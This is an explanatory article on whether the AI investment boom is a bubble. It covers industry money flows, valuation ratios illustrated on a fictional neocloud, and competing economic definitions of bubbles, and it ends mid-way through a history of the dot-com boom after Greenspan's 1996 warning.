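# The AI bubble: what the term means, how it compares with the dot-com bubble, and what would count as a bursting

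## The AI boom and the measures used to judge it

Critics call the boom in artificial intelligence an "AI bubble" when they think investors are paying too much. Companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres. *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, in Chicago Booth Review, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that this spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Share prices have risen on the hope that profits will follow, and economists disagree about whether those prices make sense.

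Gary Gensler, who ran the US stock-market regulator under President Biden, told CNN in November 2026 that AI is "already a bubble" (Wilkins, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*, 2026). Others are less certain. In a conversation that the economist Paul Krugman published as *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Jared Bernstein, a former White House economic adviser, settled on "probably a bubble", while Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain". Jason Furman, another former adviser, said a bubble would not surprise him, yet he keeps his savings in a global stock fund that includes AI companies.

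Bernstein also expects AI to raise productivity, perhaps dramatically. The two views are compatible because whether AI works, whether its makers will profit, and whether their shares are priced correctly are separate questions. Competition can pass most of the gains from a useful technology to its customers, and even a company with excellent profits can be a bad purchase at its current price. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in late 2025 that even if AI succeeds, some of the companies that investors now value highly may not be among the winners, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025).

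### Who pays whom

Businesses and individuals pay for AI services, for example through a monthly chatbot subscription or a fee for each piece of text or code that a model produces. Much of this revenue goes to AI developers, the companies that train the models. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, attributes more than half of all actual AI revenue to Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

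Developers need enormous computing power and rent most of it, mainly from the hyperscalers. These are the largest cloud computing companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet's Google. Smaller firms known as neoclouds do the same business with less capital. TechSpot lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale as examples, and reports that neoclouds accept margins of roughly 20%, which the big clouds never would. The roles overlap considerably, since Google also trains its own models and Microsoft is a customer of the neoclouds.

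Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay rent to data centre owners, whose revenue, according to Catalyst, comes essentially from property leases. Suppliers such as Vertiv and Eaton sell cooling and electrical equipment for the construction of data centres. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI runs on, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of all AI chips. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), a statistical study of technology shares, identifies TSMC and the Dutch company ASML as bottlenecks in advanced chip production, and also includes Micron for the fast memory that AI processors need.

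A data centre costs money long before it earns any. Hyperscalers at first covered the gap with cash from their older businesses. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026*, the investment AI-focused companies needed outgrew their own cash in 2025, and they turned to outside finance. Oracle borrowed first, then Meta, and then even Google, as Nishball, Cheang and Fong recount in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (2026). Neoclouds could never fund themselves from existing businesses. TechSpot explains that lenders would finance their processors only if a customer had already signed a contract to use them, which stopped these firms from building ahead of demand.

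Some of the money also flows back from supplier to customer, which is known as circular financing. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends on computing power that runs on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's investment can return to it as revenue. The sums can differ widely from the headlines. *The economics of the AI boom* notes that Nvidia had put in $30 billion when its chief executive said in March 2026 that a proposed $100 billion investment was "not in the cards". *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* explains such deals as a transfer of risk, in which chip makers take on part of the risk of weak demand that hyperscalers used to bear alone.

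The AI industry as a whole can earn a return only if enough money comes in from outside, however much circulates within it. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* concludes that other large American businesses would presumably have to pay for AI tools to justify the build-out. In *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, Landymore (2026) describes business customers who were alarmed by their AI bills and set tighter limits or moved some of the work to cheaper Chinese models. If many customers do this, AI developers will earn less revenue and rent less computing power, which will give hyperscalers less reason to order chips.

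### The measures, on one invented company

Harrow Compute is a fictional neocloud that has been in business for ten years. Its older machines have no remaining value in its accounts. The example leaves out interest and tax.

| Harrow Compute | |
|---|---|
| Shares | 10 million, trading at $50 each |
| Revenue last year | $100 million |
| Running costs paid in cash (power, wages, rent) | $55 million |
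| Servers bought at the start of the year | $100 million, with an expected life of five years |
| Average yearly profit over ten years, adjusted for inflation | $10 million |
| Revenue in December alone | $12 million |

Harrow's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, which comes to $500 million. This figure applies the price of the latest trade to every share, including the millions that did not change hands, so it is not a sum that anyone has paid. If the price falls to $45, the market value falls by $50 million, although no cash has left the company.

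The $100 million spent on servers is capital spending, which means money spent on long-lived assets. Accountants spread it over the expected life of the machines, and each year's share, here $20 million, is called depreciation. Harrow's profit is therefore $100 million in revenue minus $55 million in other costs and $20 million in depreciation, which leaves $25 million, or $2.50 a share.

A share price of $50 divided by earnings of $2.50 per share gives a price-earnings ratio of 20, meaning a buyer pays $20 for each dollar of last year's profit. Analysts often use forecast profit instead. If they expect Harrow to earn $40 million next year, the ratio drops to 12.5, and the shares look much cheaper even though their price hasn't changed. Anyone comparing two price-earnings ratios has to know whether each uses past or forecast profit.

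The price-earnings ratio also depends heavily on the guess that the servers will last five years. If they are out of date after three, depreciation rises to about $33 million a year, profit falls to about $12 million, and the ratio jumps from 20 to 43, even though the machines and customers are the same. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, warn that AI chips may have shorter useful lives if the design of AI models changes, or if the work of running them moves to more efficient hardware.

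CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, divides price by the average of ten years of inflation-adjusted profits. Harrow's is 50. The long average keeps one exceptional year from distorting the ratio. Analysts mostly apply CAPE to a whole market index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies. The ratio is high for a company that has grown as fast as Harrow, partly because the average still includes the years when it was tiny. The Bank of England likewise says that traditional measures do not usually capture forecasts of strong long-term growth, which many AI share prices depend on.

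A profitable company can spend more cash than it takes in. Harrow took in $100 million and paid out $55 million to run the business, so its operations produced $45 million in cash. It then spent $100 million on servers. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was therefore minus $55 million. Despite its healthy profit, Harrow has to cover that shortfall from savings, by borrowing or by selling new shares. In 2026, Google had its first quarter of negative free cash flow and raised $50 billion by selling shares, TechSpot reported that August.

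If Harrow had rented its servers, it would be using the same machines, but the rent would count as a running cost and the capital spending would not appear in its accounts. Microsoft's short-term deals with neoclouds work this way, according to the fund manager Capital Group's *How to spot an AI bubble*. The year's capital spending also excludes leases that a company has signed but that have not yet begun, and TechSpot puts Microsoft's leases of this kind at $329 billion. Totals of capital spending can therefore leave out a large part of what companies have promised to pay.

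AI developers like to quote annualised or "run-rate" revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Harrow's December revenue of $12 million gives a run rate of $144 million, compared with the $100 million that customers paid over the year. For a fast-growing business the run rate is more up to date than the yearly total, but it is an extrapolation. If $3 million of December's revenue came from a one-off job, the run rate is $36 million too high.

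These figures are shortcuts for estimating Harrow's fundamental value, which is what its expected future income is worth today. Each is unreliable in different circumstances.

### Four things people call "the AI bubble"

The term "AI bubble" covers at least four separate complaints: that listed shares cost too much, that private companies are overvalued, that the industry is building too many data centres, and that it is borrowing too much. Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble*, from October 2026, applies the word "bubble" to the spending spree on building AI. A commentary in INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of a French business school, places the bubble more in start-ups that have not yet gone public than in listed shares.

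The term "AI bubble" usually refers to overpriced listed shares. This meaning also has the widest reach, because AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by market value in mid-2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England. Shares can be overpriced even if every data centre is in use. Wang and Chen point out that a chip maker may have real customers and high margins, but its shares may still cost too much if buyers assume that today's chip shortage will last indefinitely.

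Private companies have no daily share price. A few investors agree on a valuation when they put in new money, and the terms are often opaque. These investors can overpay even when the stock market is not overvalued, and they bear the loss first. According to a commentary in INSEAD Knowledge, the likely losers are venture capitalists who keep funding start-ups with no clear path to profit. When a private company lists its shares, any error in its valuation also affects stock market investors. Anthropic listed on 18 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion.

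Overbuilding concerns physical capacity. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* asks whether the billions spent on data centres will bring sufficient returns. A hyperscaler might build too much with its own cash, perhaps because it fears losing customers to a rival. Its shareholders would then earn a poor return, but no lender would lose money, and if investors had expected the waste, the share price might already reflect it.

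Borrowing to build data centres can go wrong even when they are full. A developer might take out a fifteen-year loan on a data centre whose chips will be obsolete in five years. Even if every machine has a paying user today and the developer has no listed shares that could be overpriced, much of the equipment meant to repay the loan will be obsolete before the loan is due. Wang and Chen describe this mismatch and compare it with the fibre-optic networks of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but often had the wrong financing and came at the wrong time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes a different risk. Companies' financing of AI has expanded very fast, in a form the Bank calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and it ties parts of the global financial system more closely together, so stress in one area is more likely to reach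 another.

In practice the four tend to grow together, since high share prices make it easier to raise money, and companies build more when money is easy to raise. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, sees simultaneous excesses in valuation, ownership (investors holding too much of the same thing), investment and debt, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Wang and Chen instead divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. They use the term "segmented bubble" when some layers are overpriced while income supports the prices of others.

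### How the phrase spread, 2023 to 2026

People started calling AI a bubble almost as soon as the boom began. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT launched and around the time Nvidia's market value first reached $1 trillion, Bank of America strategist Michael Hartnett called AI a "baby bubble". In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published a research report titled "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" At this stage, most of the discussion came from people who wrote for investors professionally.

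The idea of an AI bubble reached a general audience in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched far costlier rivals, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day. In August Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he thought AI was in a bubble. Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argued that AI was in a bubble in *The New York Times* in October. By then Nvidia was worth $4.7 trillion, and The Week's *AI: is the bubble about to burst?* had reported that people were "shouting about an AI bubble".

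During 2026, the debate shifted from whether a bubble existed to whether it was ending. After steep falls in South Korean shares in July, and in Chinese technology shares by October, newspapers wrote that the AI bubble had burst in those countries. In September, CBS News published *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* By November, with American technology shares falling too, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, was describing a world economy "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". Wilkins remarks that a year earlier hardly any major financial authority would have admitted there was a bubble. They may have avoided the word, but the Bank of England had already warned in October 2025 that AI shares might fall sharply.

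## What economists mean by a bubble

Economists have never agreed on what a bubble is or even, according to *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), on whether the word describes a single asset, an industry or a whole economy. In *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), the published version of his Nobel lecture, Robert Shiller says he suspects that the lack of an agreed definition explains part of the long dispute over whether bubbles exist. Without one, two people can accept the same figures on AI shares and still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

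### Fundamental value as a formula

A share entitles its owner to a stream of future payouts. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because an investor could earn a return on today's money in the meantime. Someone who requires 8% a year will pay about 93 cents for a dollar due in one year (1/1.08) and about 86 cents for a dollar due in two. The sum of all these discounted payouts is the share's fundamental value. If the payout grows at the same rate for ever, the sum simplifies to

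P = D/(r − g)

where P is the price, D is next year's payout, r is the return that investors require and g is the yearly growth of the payout.

Suppose that Harrow Compute, the fictional neocloud, stops expanding and will pay its shareholders $1.50 a share next year. If investors require an 8% annual return and expect the payout to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 1.50/(0.08 − 0.05), or $50, which is 33 times the payout. A buyer at that price earns 3% in cash and 5% from the rise in the share price. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the share is worth 1.50/0.04, or $37.50, which is 25 times the payout. The price falls by a quarter even though investors were rational throughout and Harrow has lost no customers.

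The table gives the price as a multiple of next year's payout.

| Yearly growth of the payout | Investors require 8% | Investors require 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 17 |
| 4% | 25 | 20 |
| 5% | 33 | 25 |
| 6% | 50 | 33 |
| 7% | 100 | 50 |

A change in the required return matters as much as a change in growth. If investors still expect 5% growth but become more nervous and require 9%, the multiple also drops from 33 to 25. The effect is largest when growth is close to the required return. If the required return is 8%, raising expected growth from 6% to 7% doubles the price. The formula breaks down if growth reaches the required return, so for a company growing by 50% a year, analysts forecast the fast years one by one and apply the formula only to the slower years that follow.

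Most of the value also comes from payouts far in the future. In the $50 example, the first ten years of payouts make up only about a quarter of the price. Someone who buys AI shares in 2026 is mostly paying for income that the companies may earn after 2036, and today's accounts contain little information about that income.

### A price above fundamental value

Economists most commonly define a bubble as a price well above fundamental value that buyers pay because they expect to resell at a higher price. An investor who pays $50 for a Harrow share because she expects 5% growth has made a forecasting mistake if growth turns out to be 4%. An investor who thinks the share is worth $37.50, but pays $50 because he expects to sell it for $60, is taking part in a bubble. Both pay $50, so an observer cannot tell from the price alone which kind of buyer set it.

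The price-earnings ratio is a common first check, but it can mislead if profits won't last. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator, Higgins, who suggests that with AI "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". The largest technology companies' shares look reasonably priced because their profits are high, but those profits could shrink if demand for AI falls short of what the companies have built for. In that case, D in the formula would be too high even though the multiple was reasonable.

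### Fama's predictable decline

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, is best known for the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. In his prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, he defined a bubble as "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in Engsted 2014, *Fama on bubbles*). Fama thought policymakers used the word in roughly this sense, and he argued that the evidence did not support the idea.

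Fama's definition is stricter than that of Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who held that only the bursting confirms a bubble. Fama also requires that someone had a reliable way to predict the fall, because prices can crash on bad news that nobody could have foreseen. In an efficient market this should be impossible, since investors who foresaw a fall would sell and bring it about immediately.

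Fama and his co-authors tried to forecast the returns on American shares from interest rates and from dividends relative to prices. When prices were high relative to dividends, later returns tended to be low. Some forecasts were negative, but none was far enough below zero to rule out chance. Engsted objects that other researchers did find signs of negative returns to come. In January 2000, for example, Shiller concluded from price-earnings ratios that returns over the next ten years would on average be substantially negative.

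Greenwood, Shleifer and Yang (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, agree with Fama that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices does not predict unusually low returns on average, but they find that it makes a crash much more likely. In the average, gains in industries that keep rising offset the crashes. Whether a higher risk of a crash counts as a "predictable" decline depends partly on how the term is defined, and Fama's wording suggests that it does not.

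Fama's supporters also have an explanation for why high prices tend to precede low returns. *Bursting the Bubble* (DeRosa, 2021) draws on the economist John Cochrane's study of American shares from 1947 to 2009. When prices were high relative to dividends, low returns followed, rather than unusually fast dividend growth. In terms of the formula, prices had moved almost entirely because of changes in r rather than g. DeRosa considers this rational because in good times people have income to spare and worry less about losses, so they save more and accept a lower return, which pushes prices up.

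Prices and dividends look the same whether buyers rationally accept a low return or are carried away by enthusiasm and accept one, perhaps without noticing. As DeRosa acknowledges, Fama himself wrote that it is hard to tell irrational bubbles from rational changes in the return investors expect.

### Shiller's spreading enthusiasm

Shiller defines a bubble by how investors behave. It begins when "news of price increases spurs investor enthusiasm", which spreads from person to person like a disease. People repeat and improve the stories that might justify the higher price. Others buy despite their doubts, some out of envy of friends who have made money and some for the thrill of the gamble. Their purchases raise the price further, which creates more news.

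Investors don't have to be mad for a bubble to form. Shiller compares them to the audience at a debate, where a skilful speaker can win people over to either side by choosing which facts to stress. When prices rise, journalists and investors bring up the facts that favour the boom, and most of those facts may be true. An investor can therefore be right that AI is improving quickly and still be caught up in a bubble.

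Shiller compared American share prices since 1871 with what the shares turned out to be worth, given the dividends that companies later paid. If prices were good forecasts of that value, they should have varied less than it did, but they varied far more. Shiller took this to mean that news about future income could not explain most of the movement in the stock market. His calculation assumed that the return investors require stays constant, but Cochrane argues that changes in that return account for all of the supposedly excessive movement.

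Shiller does not think a bubble has to end in a sudden, permanent collapse. The American stock market booms that ended abruptly in 1929, 2000 and 2007 were all followed by new booms within a few years. He has sometimes wished for a metaphor other than "bubble", such as *Windhandel* ("wind trade"), a Dutch term from the tulip boom of the 1600s.

### Kindleberger and Minsky on the course of a boom

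In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger built on the ideas of the economist Hyman Minsky and described bubbles as one stage in a sequence. The sequence starts when an outside event, often a new technology, creates opportunities for profit. Investment rises and banks lend more. In the euphoric phase, people borrow to buy assets they intend to resell. Distress follows when prices stop rising and some borrowers struggle to pay. This distress can turn into a panic, in which everyone tries to sell at once. Kindleberger called this "a rush into money".

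Minsky's main contribution was to explain why a boom makes the financial system more fragile. He sorted borrowers by how they could pay their debts. Suppose a company's operations bring in $45 million in cash a year. If it owes $40 million a year in interest and repayments, it can pay everything from that cash, which Minsky called hedge finance. If it owes $30 million in interest and another $30 million in repayments, it can pay the interest but needs new loans to cover some of the repayments, which he called speculative finance. If the interest alone is $50 million, the company has to borrow or sell assets just to pay it. Minsky called this Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi, though the borrower need not be dishonest.

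In a long boom few borrowers fail, so lenders relax and more companies move from the first position to the second and third. A company in the third position depends on rising asset prices, because lenders will keep lending only while its assets seem to gain value each year. The boom can then end because lenders refuse to renew their loans, even without any bad news about the technology.

Economists can use Minsky's scheme to judge how far a boom has gone before any crash, by looking at who is borrowing and how they expect to repay. It is less useful for judging whether a share is overpriced, because a company with no debt could still trade at an absurd price.

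### Rational bubbles

Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in 1982 that a bubble can exist even when all buyers are rational. They split a share's price into its fundamental value and an extra amount, the bubble, which buyers pay only because they expect others to pay it later.

Suppose Harrow's shares trade at $50 and everyone knows their fundamental value is $40, so the bubble is $10. Each year the bubble has a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of vanishing. Investors who require an 8% annual return will hold the shares only if they expect the bubble to average $10.80 after a year. Because it may vanish, it must grow to $12 if it survives, and keep growing by 20% a year for as long as it lasts (1.08/0.9 = 1.2). If the chance of survival were only 80%, it would have to grow by 35% a year. Prices may therefore rise faster as a crash becomes more likely, because investors want compensation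 for the risk.

If Harrow's fundamental value grows by 5% a year, a bubble that survives ten years will rise from a fifth of the share price to nearly half. The bubble has about a 35% chance of lasting that long. It will almost certainly burst eventually, but the expected return each year is still 8%, the same as without a bubble. Engsted points out that Fama's test would miss this bubble because the decline is never predictable. Engsted also finds it odd that Fama, a firm believer in rational markets, has apparently never said publicly what he thinks of rational bubbles.

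In theory, a rational bubble can exist only under strict conditions. The price can have no known upper limit, because nobody would buy just before the limit, so nobody would buy just before that, and so on back to the present. The bubble must also have been in the price since the shares first traded, because if it is worth zero today, rational investors must expect it to be worth zero tomorrow. And the required return cannot be higher than the economy's growth rate, or the bubble would eventually outgrow everything that people could use to buy it. Tirole (1982) argued in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* that price bubbles depend on traders who do not look far enough ahead.

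The economists Michael Spence and Mohamed El-Erian have called the AI boom a "rational bubble", according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger. El-Erian expects it to burst and some companies to fail, but he thinks the spending is a reasonable response to a technology that will leave the economy better off. This use of the term is looser than Blanchard and Watson's because it refers to the benefit to society. In their model, a bubble is rational because each buyer gets fair odds, even if the underlying technology is worthless.

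### Why informed investors may not correct a bubble

Investors who know that a share is too expensive have a reason to bet against it until the price comes down. They usually do this by short selling, in which they borrow a share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it.

Short selling a bubble is dangerous because the price can rise a long way before it falls. Jason Furman, one of the two economists in Krugman's published conversation of November 2026, decided in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble. The company's market value had passed those of Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars and they made around 10 million. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so an investor who sold short $1,000 worth of them in 2017 would have needed about $21,000 to buy them back. A short seller's losses have no limit, whereas someone who buys a share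 can lose only what they paid for it. Brokers also demand more cash as losses mount, so a short seller who is right about a bubble may run out of money before the price falls.

Short selling is sometimes impossible. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, for example, it had no publicly traded shares to borrow, so people who thought its valuation was absurd had no direct way to push it down.

Informed investors may also prefer to join in. In a model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, which Engsted summarises, overconfident investors start the bubble. Rational investors recognise it, but none of them knows when the others will sell, so each finds it profitable to hold on for a while. Suppose one of them holds a Harrow share, whose price includes the $10 bubble, and believes that if the bubble bursts, she has an even chance of selling first and recovering the $10. Her expected return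 on the $10 is then 13% instead of 8%. Each investor may think she will sell first, even though they can't all do so. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel later found that many hedge funds had behaved this way at the end of the 1990s.

Fund managers also have reason to stay in an overpriced industry because clients compare them with their rivals every year. A manager who avoids the industry for three years may have no clients left when it crashes. The fact that experienced investors own AI shares is therefore weak evidence that the shares are correctly priced.

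### Where economists stood in November 2026

Each definition requires different evidence. Statistical tests can supply some of it, but not all.

| Definition | Evidence needed to call AI shares a bubble |
|---|---|
| Price above fundamental value | Reasonable forecasts of payouts and a reasonable required return that together give a value far below the market price, plus signs that buyers are counting on resale |
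| Predictable decline (Fama) | A forecasting rule, fixed in advance, that has worked in earlier booms and now points to a fall |
| Spreading enthusiasm (Shiller) | Surveys and trading records in which new groups of people buy because prices have risen and others have made money |
| Course of a boom (Kindleberger and Minsky) | Debts that grow faster than the borrowers' income, and more borrowers who need new loans to pay old ones |
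| Rational bubble (Blanchard and Watson) | Prices that pull away from payouts ever faster, without a matching rise in expected payouts |

Jared Bernstein bases his verdict of "probably a bubble" mainly on fundamental value. He and Ryan Cummings compared what hyperscalers and AI developers were spending, and expected to spend, with plausible projections of their earnings, and found a large gap. The gap is evidence that investors expect too much income, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are buying to resell, which is the other half of the definition. Bernstein has since added a concern closer to Minsky's, the growing debt used to finance the build-out.

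Paul Krugman also finds the valuations hard to understand, because the companies that spent the most during the dot-com boom captured little of the gain. His doubts about calling AI a bubble come from what he calls "sociological correlates", which are close to Shiller's definition. He recalls that bars in the late 1990s showed the business channel CNBC instead of sport, and that the housing boom had television programmes such as *Flip This House*. Krugman sees no comparable popular obsession now, and most of the spending comes from established companies. In *What would the stock market and economy look like without AI?* (February 2026), Eric Swanson, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, likewise recalls much more euphoria around dot-com companies, many of which had no profits.

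A craze could also take hold among executives instead of the public. Krugman half-jokingly calls the boom a "tech-bro midlife crisis", suggesting that long-established technology billionaires are trying to repeat their former glory. Shiller's definition of a bubble, which involves an ever larger class of investors, would only partly fit such a craze. Share ownership is a poor measure of public enthusiasm, because anyone who saves through a fund that tracks the S&P 500 owns shares in AI companies.

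Furman said he takes different sides on different days. His case for a bubble is that customers can switch easily between AI developers. Google could win 90% of the search market, but a customer who complains to Anthropic's Claude about the bill can get help moving to ChatGPT. Older models are also good enough for most purposes, much as most drivers have no use for a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour. Both points imply lower profits than investors may expect. On the other side, he cites his mistake about Tesla and the possibility that even a small chance of vast profits could justify Anthropic's price. He calls himself "too humble" to act on his own analysis. Unlike Fama, Furman accepts that there may be a bubble, though he doubts his ability to recognise one.

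Gary Gensler is the most definite of the four. According to Wilkins, he expects a downturn to begin before the 2028 presidential election. His reasoning resembles Kindleberger's. He told CNN that markets pay for the infrastructure of a new technology before the revenue arrives, and that at some point the investment "plateaus, it retrenches". His examples are electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Both booms ended in a crash, so they cannot show how often heavy investment in a new technology ends that way. Estimating that would require counting all such booms, including those that levelled off without a crash.

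## From Greenspan's warning to the dot-com crash

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a lecture in Washington called *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996). Much of it was a history of American disputes over money, but it became famous for the phrase "irrational exuberance", which he used late in the lecture. People still used the phrase for the investor mood that creates a stock market bubble when Greenspan died in June 2026, aged 100, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune.

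### The briefing and the question

Two days before the lecture, Greenspan and the rest of the Federal Reserve's board had met privately with nine outside experts. The experts gave presentations and the board listened, Robert Shiller said in *Market Experts Talk, Fed Chairman Greenspan Listens* (Murray and Hiday, 1996). Abby Joseph Cohen of Goldman Sachs argued that changes in the economy justified high share prices, while Shiller and the Harvard economist John Campbell expected poor returns for years to come.

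Campbell and Shiller reasoned that share prices had usually stayed within a certain range relative to dividends. When prices are unusually high, the ratio can return to normal because dividends catch up or because prices fall. In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (2001), an update of their testimony, they used American data going back to 1872 to see which had happened. Nearly all of the adjustment had come from changes in prices. The starting ratio explained 63% of the variation in how far prices moved before the ratio returned to its average, but only a quarter of 1% of the variation in dividends.

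The wait, however, had lasted from one to twenty years. Over a single year, the ratio explained less than 1% of the movement in prices. Campbell and Shiller's gloomy forecast for the next decade was therefore of almost no help to an investor deciding whether to sell that month.

Greenspan discussed share prices in the lecture while asking which prices a central bank should try to keep stable. He said that low inflation supports higher share prices by making the future less uncertain. He then asked how "we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", leaving them open to "unexpected and prolonged contractions" like those in Japan over the previous decade. He did not answer the question or say that American shares were too expensive. He added that a central bank need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens production, jobs or stable prices. The crash of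 October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day, had done the economy little harm.

Greenspan later wrote that he had hedged the remark carefully, according to R Street's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*. Robert Rubin, the treasury secretary, had advised him not to talk about share prices in public, because doing so would probably backfire and show that he knew no more than anyone else. Investors still took the remark as a warning, and some may have feared that higher interest rates would follow. Share prices fell by about 3% in Tokyo and Hong Kong and 4% in London and Frankfurt. In New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped 144 points in half an hour, but CNNfn's *Dow ends wild day down 55* (1996) reported that it had recovered almost two-thirds of that by the close. It ended the day down less than 1%.

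### The warning tested against prices

The Nasdaq Composite covers the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where most of the new internet companies listed. It had closed above 1,300 for the first time on the day of the briefing.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Compared with early December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1996 | 1,300 | |
| 16 July 1998 | 2,001 | up 54% |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | up 288% |
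| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | down 14% |
| 23 April 2015 | 5,056 | up 289% |

Someone who sold Nasdaq shares after the speech and waited until October 2002 could have bought them back for about 14% less, and would also have earned nearly six years of interest. Few people could have waited calmly, because the shares kept rising for more than three of those years, to almost four times the sale price. Adjusted for inflation, the index was back at its 1996 level by September 2001, according to R Street.

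The S&P 500, by contrast, did not return to its level at the time of Greenspan's warning even in the crash of 2000 to 2002. It stood at 744 when he spoke, according to Calculated Risk (2009), in *Party Like It's ... 1996*. It dipped to 737 in 1997, then roughly doubled. It did not fall below 744 again until late February 2009, during a banking crisis, and closed at about 735 on the 27th. By then, someone who sold when Greenspan spoke would have missed more than twelve years of dividends. Crediting the 1996 warning with the 2009 low would be a stretch, because that low came after a separate housing bubble.

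Greenspan later told Fortune that anyone who left the market after his speech would have missed a further 80% rise. Fortune (2025) puts the figure closer to 100%.

Some economists think there was not yet a bubble when Greenspan gave his warning. In *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble*, DeLong and Magin (2006) calculated what investors who bought Nasdaq shares in each month would have earned by October 2005. Shares bought on the day of the speech had returned 8.1% a year after inflation. Because this was more than the 6.5% that American shares have earned over the long run, they concluded that the bubble had not yet begun. By their stricter tests, which required returns below those on bonds or below zero, it began only in October or November 1998.

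The 8.1% is hard to reconcile with the index. DeLong and Magin put the Nasdaq in 2005 at about 40% of its peak, or roughly 2,000. A rise from 1,300 to 2,000 in just under nine years is about 5% a year before inflation, and technology companies paid few dividends. On those figures, shares bought in December 1996 did worse than the long-run average, though buyers still made money. The result also depends heavily on the end date. If the period had ended in October 2002, the same method would have shown a loss.

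The later date has better support. R Street also concludes that the best time for a warning was the end of November 1998, because someone who bought stocks then had gained nothing after inflation by the time Greenspan retired in 2006. By that measure, Greenspan's warning came about two years early.

Jason Furman's experience with Tesla, which he decided was a bubble in 2017, shows the risk of calling a bubble too early. In his conversation with Krugman, he concedes that even if Tesla collapses, "there's no collapse that's going to make me correct". The price has risen about 2,000% since he made the call, so it would have to fall by more than 95% just to return to where it was. The Nasdaq had to fall 74% from its peak to return to its level at the time of Greenspan's speech, and it fell 78%. If the boom had run a little further or the crash had stopped a little sooner, people might now remember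 the speech as a false alarm, even though there would still have been a bubble.

Good timing may owe little to skill. Krugman published a newspaper column on the boom on 12 March 2000, two days after the peak. In *Have We Been Partying Like It's 1999* he attributes the timing to "sheer luck".

### How the bubble grew

The boom began with a real change in how people used computers. The World Wide Web dates from 1991, and the Mosaic browser made it easy to use from 1993. By 1995 more than 40 million people were online. Amazon and eBay started that year, and when Amazon went public in 1997, its revenue had grown 900% in a year. Interest rates were falling, and in 1997 Congress cut the tax on profits from selling shares, which made speculation more attractive.

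Many founders believed that the first company to sign up many customers would keep them, since some services become more useful as more people join. They tried to "get big fast", as the motto went, by giving products away or selling them at a loss and by advertising heavily. The strategy was reasonable for a few companies, but not for every firm that tried it in the same market, since only one could become the largest. It also meant that investors could learn little from a young company's losses, because a future monopolist and a hopeless business might both lose money for years.

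Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for part-ownership, paid for the first years. They could get their money back quickly if a company sold shares to the public. When the browser company Netscape did so on 9 August 1995, its shares went on sale at $28, reached $75 within hours and ended the day at $58.25. Many commentators date the bubble from that day, but even the closing price was too low. DeLong and Magin point out that investors who bought shares at that price and held them until AOL took over the company in 1999 earned 35% a year after inflation.

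First-day gains were large partly because few shares were on sale. Suppose a company has 50 million shares and sells 5 million of them at $20. Demand pushes the price to $60 by the evening. The company's market value is now $3 billion, although buyers have paid the company only $100 million, and the most enthusiastic of them have set the price for all 50 million shares. Founders, employees and early investors own the other 45 million and have usually promised not to sell for about six months, a period known as the lock-up. Sceptics can do little to lower the price, because there are hardly any shares to borrow and sell short.

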